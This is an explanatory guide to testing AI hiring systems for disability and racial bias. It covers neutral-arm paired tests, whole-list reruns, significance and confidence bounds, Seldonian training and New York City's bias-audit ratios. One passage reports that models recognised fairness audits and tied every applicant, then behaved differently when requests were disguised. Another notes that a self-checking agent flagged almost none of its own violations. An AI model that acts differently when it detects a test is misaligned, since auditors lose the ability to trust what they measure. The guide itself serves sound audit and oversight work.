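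With every route closed, the rule amounts to a two-sided rule with a short list of exceptions. For example, the AI may not use disability at all, except to add four points for applicants who declare one. This is easier to inspect than a general permission to favor, but whoever writes the rule has to foresee each case that deserves help. A cinema with empty seats can let its staff give discounts at their discretion. An employer with three traineeships and hundreds of applicants has more reason to accept the strict rule, and can let the AI refer unusual cases to a person who is accountable for the decision.

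## Testing whether a system keeps the rule

Once the rule is written, the employer with three traineeships has to test what the AI does with applicants' files. An inspector should add a neutral version of each file, check that it is neutral, test the whole list, work out how far chance could explain the results, and keep checking once the system is in use. The order matters because no statistical method can correct a test that compared the wrong files.

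### Add a neutral arm

In a *paired test*, the tester submits two files that are identical except for the factor and compares the decisions. Suppose an AI shortlists an applicant 50% of the time when the file is marked "disabled" and 56% of the time when it is marked "not disabled". The AI may be penalizing disabled applicants, favoring the others, or both. It fails the own-factor test in every case. But if the employer uses a pass mark and measures harm from the no-use baseline, the AI breaks a rule that protects disabled applicants only if it penalizes them.

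A neutral arm, here a file that doesn't mention disability, divides the gap into two parts:

penalty = *p*(neutral) − *p*(disabled)

favor = *p*(not disabled) − *p*(neutral)

If the AI shortlists the neutral file 56% of the time, the whole six-point gap is a penalty for people with a disability. If it shortlists that file 50% of the time, the whole gap is a favor to people without one. At 54%, four of the six points are a penalty and two are a favor.

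In *Endophilia or Exophobia*, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012) used this design to study exam grading at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. They had yellow sheets put on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling students to write only their ID number on the exam. The exams office had already assigned the desks, so students couldn't choose to sit there. The graders therefore saw names on some exams but not others. The study covered 1,495 exams and 42 graders.

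The researchers compared German students whose names were visible with German students whose names were hidden, and did the same for other nationalities, so any difference in how Germans write English canceled out. When the grader and student had the same nationality, a visible name raised the score by 0.165 standard deviations, enough to move an average answer to the 57th percentile. When their nationalities differed, a visible name did not lower the score. Comparing only named exams could have made this favoritism look like a penalty on foreign students.

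Language models showed a different pattern in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which tested conformity by giving 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Of the 9.1-point gap between the two groups, about 3.5 points came from extra trust in the model's own group and 5.6 from reduced trust in the other.

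When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity in the neutral arm fell to 6.7%, and the average differences between groups were no longer clear. An inspector should therefore run all three versions with the same prompt and settings, preferably those the employer will use.

### Check that the neutral arm is neutral

Leaving a fact out of a file doesn't guarantee neutral treatment. The system may guess the fact, count the omission against the person, or treat the file as a mixture of the groups the person might belong to.

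Feld and colleagues looked for all three. Some graders could have looked up the missing names, but the favoritism was similar among those who said they hadn't. Four of the 33 graders who answered a survey said that missing names annoyed them, and the favoritism remained when those four were left out.

The third possibility is harder to spot. Suppose an AI takes six points from disabled applicants and adds none for anyone. If it scores files that don't mention disability as though a tenth of those applicants were disabled, it may take 0.6 points from each of these neutral files. The inspector would then measure a penalty of 5.4 points and a nonexistent favor of 0.6. If the AI scored them as though half were disabled, the inspector would measure a penalty of three points and a favor of three. The total gap would be six points in both cases. With a faulty neutral arm, the inspector can therefore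 misjudge how much of the gap is a penalty, but will still detect the gap.

Feld and colleagues tested whether their graders behaved this way. The results didn't fit the pattern well, although for nationality the evidence against it fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold.

Models may also make assumptions about people without labels. Soffer and colleagues suggest that their models may have taken unlabeled participants for humans, which could explain why labeling them as human made no clear difference (11.8% conformity, against 13.3% without labels). Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that a résumé's clues were meant to suggest. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for White versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. A neutral arm may add little to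 such a test if the model already reads the White version as having no group clues.

A model can still infer an applicant's background after names and other obvious fields are removed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, made 620 versions of 20 de-identified résumés for jobs in Sydney. Every version listed English as the only language, and the versions differed only in a section on activities and interests. Nine models recovered the intended background from these sections at an average rate of 0.757. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 across models.

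The same study shows why deleting the whole section is a poor remedy. Models choosing between a résumé with the section and one without it tended to choose the fuller one. They chose résumés with a section that suggested no particular group 64.8% of the time, and those with ethnic clues between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time. Every group therefore appeared to be favored when compared with a résumé that lacked the section, but no group did when compared with a résumé of similar fullness. An inspector who removes a sentence about disability should replace it with an equally long sentence about something irrelevant.

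Forcing the models to choose caused another false result. When Chen and Xiao compared minority versions of résumés with Anglo ones and forbade ties, the selection rates had a ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. Once they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100.

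Allowing a system to declare ties doesn't always work well. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four older models judge how well answers followed formatting instructions. Some answers met the instructions equally well but differed in style, for example by sounding more confident. When the models compared these answers directly, they declared a tie 2.4% to 7.3% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, the scores matched 84.6% to 93.2% of the time.

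A tie can also be uninformative. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names. The models tied all of them, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran then varied the quality of the applications and balanced the names across them, so that no single request looked like an audit. The models stopped tying, and only 2% of their unprompted answers mentioned a fairness test.

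An inspector's test should use applicants of different quality, allow ties, and include at least two neutral versions, such as one that adds an irrelevant sentence and one that says "prefer not to say". If the model treats these versions differently, at least one isn't neutral. The inspector should also ask the model, in a separate session, to guess the missing factor.

### Test the whole list

The inspector changes one applicant's factor, reruns the full list, and records how everyone's chance changes. In the contest for three traineeships, changing D's file to "not disabled" removes the four-point bonus, so C gets the last traineeship instead of D.

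With a language model, the inspector has to run each version of the list many times. The table shows the effect of D's disability under the employer's scoring formula and, with invented figures, under a language model. Changes are in percentage points.

| Applicant | Change under the formula | Model: places in 100 runs, D disabled | Model: places in 100 runs, D not disabled | Change under the model |
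|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 95 | 96 | −1 |
| C | −100 | 24 | 71 | −47 |
| D | +100 | 68 | 22 | +46 |
| E | 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| F | 0 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The changes have to add up to zero because every run fills three places. If they don't, the model has probably left someone out, listed someone twice or selected the wrong number of people, and the inspector should fix that before interpreting the results. A zero total isn't evidence of fairness, since a system that penalized D would produce one too.

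D's row shows that disability helps D, so D passes the own-factor test. C's row shows that C loses out as a result. The small changes for B, E and F may be due to chance, which the inspector can check by running the same unchanged list in two batches of 100.

The inspector should repeat this for every disabled applicant and check the other applicants' results each time. Suppose the model compares disabled applicants mainly with one another. Deleting F's disability might leave F without a place but raise D's chance from 68% to 90%. F would pass the own-factor test, but D would be losing a place in 22 of 100 runs because of F's disability. A final run should set everyone's disability field to the same neutral value, to show whether the system leaves any disabled applicant worse off than the no-use baseline.

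The inspector needs to record the direction of each change. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose nine measures for auditing ranked lists. One is the average number of positions a candidate moves, ignoring direction. It counts a disabled applicant's rise of three places the same as a fall of three places, so it suits a two-sided rule. The measures can also give different results. In a trial with 100 base candidates, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the limits, but results for rank movement and ranking quality were borderline.

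The order of the files should also vary between runs. In the disguised rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran studied, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to the largest they found for race. If D always came first in one version of the list and last in the other, the inspector could mistake an effect of position for an effect of disability.

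### Work out whether chance could explain the gap

Most pairs in a paired test get the same decision twice, so they don't help determine which group the system favors. *McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. In the callback test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-coded applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. If race made no difference, we would expect these 1,396 pairs to split about evenly, with 698 each way.

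With *b* = 953 and *c* = 443, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 = 185.6.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so it is a very poor explanation for this gap. The formula treats gaps in either direction alike. To test a rule that protects Black applicants, the inspector can keep the sign:

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = 510 / √1,396 = 13.6.

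A value above 1.645 is then evidence of harm at the 5% level. A large negative value would indicate favorable treatment, which the rule permits.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement. So they also resampled whole advertisements to see how much the result varied. The gap of 2.12 percentage points had a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43.

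Testing more models or groups makes a false alarm more likely. If 14 fair models each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 51%. When Gao and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, the small gaps in favor of Black-coded names that they had found in Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer statistically significant. An inspector should choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

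### Decide how many pairs to test

Suppose the AI's decision differs in 5% of pairs, and the inspector wants to detect a gap of one percentage point. In 3% of pairs, only the applicant without a disability would succeed, and in 2%, only the disabled applicant would. With *n* pairs, the expected value of *z* is

0.01*n* / √(0.05*n*).

To have an 80% chance of exceeding 1.645, this has to be about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. Solving for *n* gives

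*n* = 2.487² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,100.

About 155 of those pairs would differ, 93 in one direction and 62 in the other. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, or about 12,400. If 10% of pairs differed instead of 5%, detecting a one-point gap would take about 6,200 pairs. Even with that many, the inspector would miss a real one-point gap one time in five.

A test can therefore find "no significant harm" because it is small. Suppose that, in 400 pairs, the system treats the disabled applicant worse in 12 and better in 8. The gap is one percentage point and *z* is 0.89, so chance could easily explain it, but the result is also compatible with a much larger penalty.

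An *upper confidence bound* shows how large. Let *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* be the measured harm. For a large number of independent pairs, the 95% bound is approximately

*U* = *d* + 1.645 √(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*).

In the small test, *U* is 2.8 percentage points. If the employer has promised that the average harm will not exceed one point, the system hasn't passed. With 10,000 pairs, 255 of which differ against disabled applicants and 245 in their favor, *U* is about 0.5 points and the system passes. This method puts the burden of proof on the system, because collecting too little data makes it harder to pass.

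The tolerance should normally be above zero. An AI that treats both versions alike has a true harm of zero, but random variation would put the upper bound on that harm above zero about 95% of the time. Only a system that favors disabled applicants can reliably meet a tolerance of zero. The employer therefore has to decide how much average harm to accept, and should do so before the test.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant racial difference in rankings for hiring, lending or triage. They had set a tolerance of 0.067 rank positions, based on the largest disparity in an earlier study of charitable aid. After collecting more hiring data, they showed that any penalty there was at most 0.052 positions, which was within the tolerance. For lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty in either could still have exceeded the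 tolerance.

They also checked their method by adding known disparities to the triage rankings. The method estimated an added disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. The traineeship employer can do the same by taking two points from disabled applicants in a test copy of the system without telling the inspector. If the inspector doesn't notice, the test is too weak to find a two-point penalty in the real system.

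### Build the bound into training

A developer can also put such a bound inside the training process. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), called methods that do this *Seldonian algorithms*, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure of bad behavior, *g*, which is zero or less when the behavior is acceptable, and the largest acceptable risk of failure, *δ*. If the training method *a* produces a model from data *D*, the method has to satisfy

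Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

For the traineeships, *g* could be the average harm to disabled applicants minus the tolerance. With *δ* = 0.05, the method is allowed at most a 5% chance of returning a model that exceeds the tolerance.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass, then uses the other to calculate an upper bound on *g*. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it reports "no solution found", which can happen because the model is harmful or because there is too little data to tell.

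Thomas and colleagues tested this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. This requirement is two-sided because it would also reject predictions that were too high for women.

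Another experiment tested a one-sided rule. A Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, and the rule prohibited a new policy from increasing dangerous low blood sugar compared with the current one. Across 200 trials, the algorithm never broke this rule, while a standard method often did, even though its training penalized low blood sugar. For hiring, the developer should use a no-use baseline for this comparison instead of the current policy.

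Later researchers have applied the idea to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. A separate model, trained on human judgments, scored the harm. The method returned a trained model only if the upper bound on its average harm score was low enough, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the scoring model measures harm. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the approach to data that other models will use, and its guarantee is meant to cover every later task.

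An employer who rents a finished model can't use the full method because, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. But the employer can still use the final step, which is to test the model on files it has kept aside and reject it if the bound is too high. If the model fails and the employer changes the prompt, the next test needs fresh files, because trying prompt after prompt on the same files would eventually produce a pass by luck.

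A bound on average harm doesn't protect each individual. It also depends on future applicants resembling those in the test, which is one reason to keep checking.

### Watch the system in use

New York City requires a yearly check on some hiring systems. Under rules that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) adopted for Local Law 144, an employer may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and has published information about the results. The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. It also gives an *impact ratio*, which for selection decisions is

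selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group.

Inspectors often compare this ratio with four-fifths, or 0.8. Yashwant and colleagues note that this threshold comes from 1978 federal guidelines. New York's law doesn't make it a pass mark.

The ratio measures something different from a one-sided test. In the earlier example of employment gaps, the employer hired 50% of disabled applicants and 90% of the others. The ratio was 0.56, far below four-fifths, although nobody's score fell because of a disability. New York's audit doesn't cover disability, but an employer can calculate the ratio for any group.

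A system can also pass the ratio test while breaking the rule. Suppose a tool would select 60% of women if it ignored sex, but a penalty reduces this to 45%. If it selects 50% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. The ratio looks acceptable despite the penalty because the women were stronger candidates.

The ratio depends on what share of people the tool selects. GPT-3.5-turbo had a 2.12-point gap and an overall callback rate of 91%, which gives a ratio of about 0.98. With a callback rate of 13%, the same gap would give about 0.85. The ratio also compares each group with the one selected most often, so favoring women, even where the rule permits it, could push the ratio for men below 0.8.

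Employers should still calculate the ratio, because it uses real applicants and can reveal a problem that the invented files missed. A low or falling ratio is a reason to run the paired test again. Employers should also repeat the full test after any change to the model or prompt, and regularly rerun a sample of real lists with the factor set to a neutral value.

Someone then has to review the cases and may not have time for all of them. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) simulated this problem with GPT-4o-mini. The model assigned scarce hospital beds to pairs of patients who were identical except for one trait, such as nationality. One version used a single agent that checked its own decisions, and the other divided the work among nine agents, two of them auditors.

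The two versions treated a similar share of pairs unequally (6.9% and 6.1%). But the single agent flagged fewer than 1% of its own decisions for breaking any of five policies, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy.

When the auditors could review only one case in each time step, they reviewed 65.6% of cases instead of all of them, but were about as good as before at spotting bias in those cases. Arslan then had them start with the riskiest cases, meaning those where the system had refused treatment or mentioned a protected trait in its reasons. This raised coverage to 91.7% without any extra capacity. The share of biased outcomes they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but that increase could have been due to chance. The numbers are small, since the coverage figures match 21 of 32 unequally treated pairs before the change and 22 of 24 after it.

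To test a one-sided rule, the reviewer should start with protected applicants who narrowly missed a place and anyone whose result changes when the system ignores the factor, rather than rely on the AI's stated reasons. The reviewer should also check some cases at random. Random checks can reveal problems that the risk ranking misses, and they give a fairer estimate of how often the system breaks the rule.

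### Match the test to the promise

The employer should decide which promise it has made before choosing a test. In the table, the protected value is "disabled".

| Reading of the rule | Test that fits | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's own disability never lowers their chance | Change one file at a time and record that applicant's chance | That disabled applicants don't lose places because of one another's disabilities |
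| Disabled applicants do no worse than if the AI ignored disability | Run the whole list again with a neutral value in every file | That the baseline is free of past discrimination and stand-ins for disability |
| The AI may favor people but never marks anyone down for disability | Compare the disabled version with a neutral arm | That the neutral file is neutral, and that favors to others cost disabled applicants no places |
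| Average harm to disabled applicants stays below a stated limit | Compare an upper confidence bound with the limit | That no individual suffers a larger harm, and that future applicants will resemble those tested |
| Nobody loses a place because of the factor | Compare everyone's chance with the no-use baseline | That the factor helps anyone, or that a later pool with fewer places would give the same result |
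| The AI selects disabled applicants at a rate close to that of others | Calculate the impact ratio | That disability didn't count against anyone |
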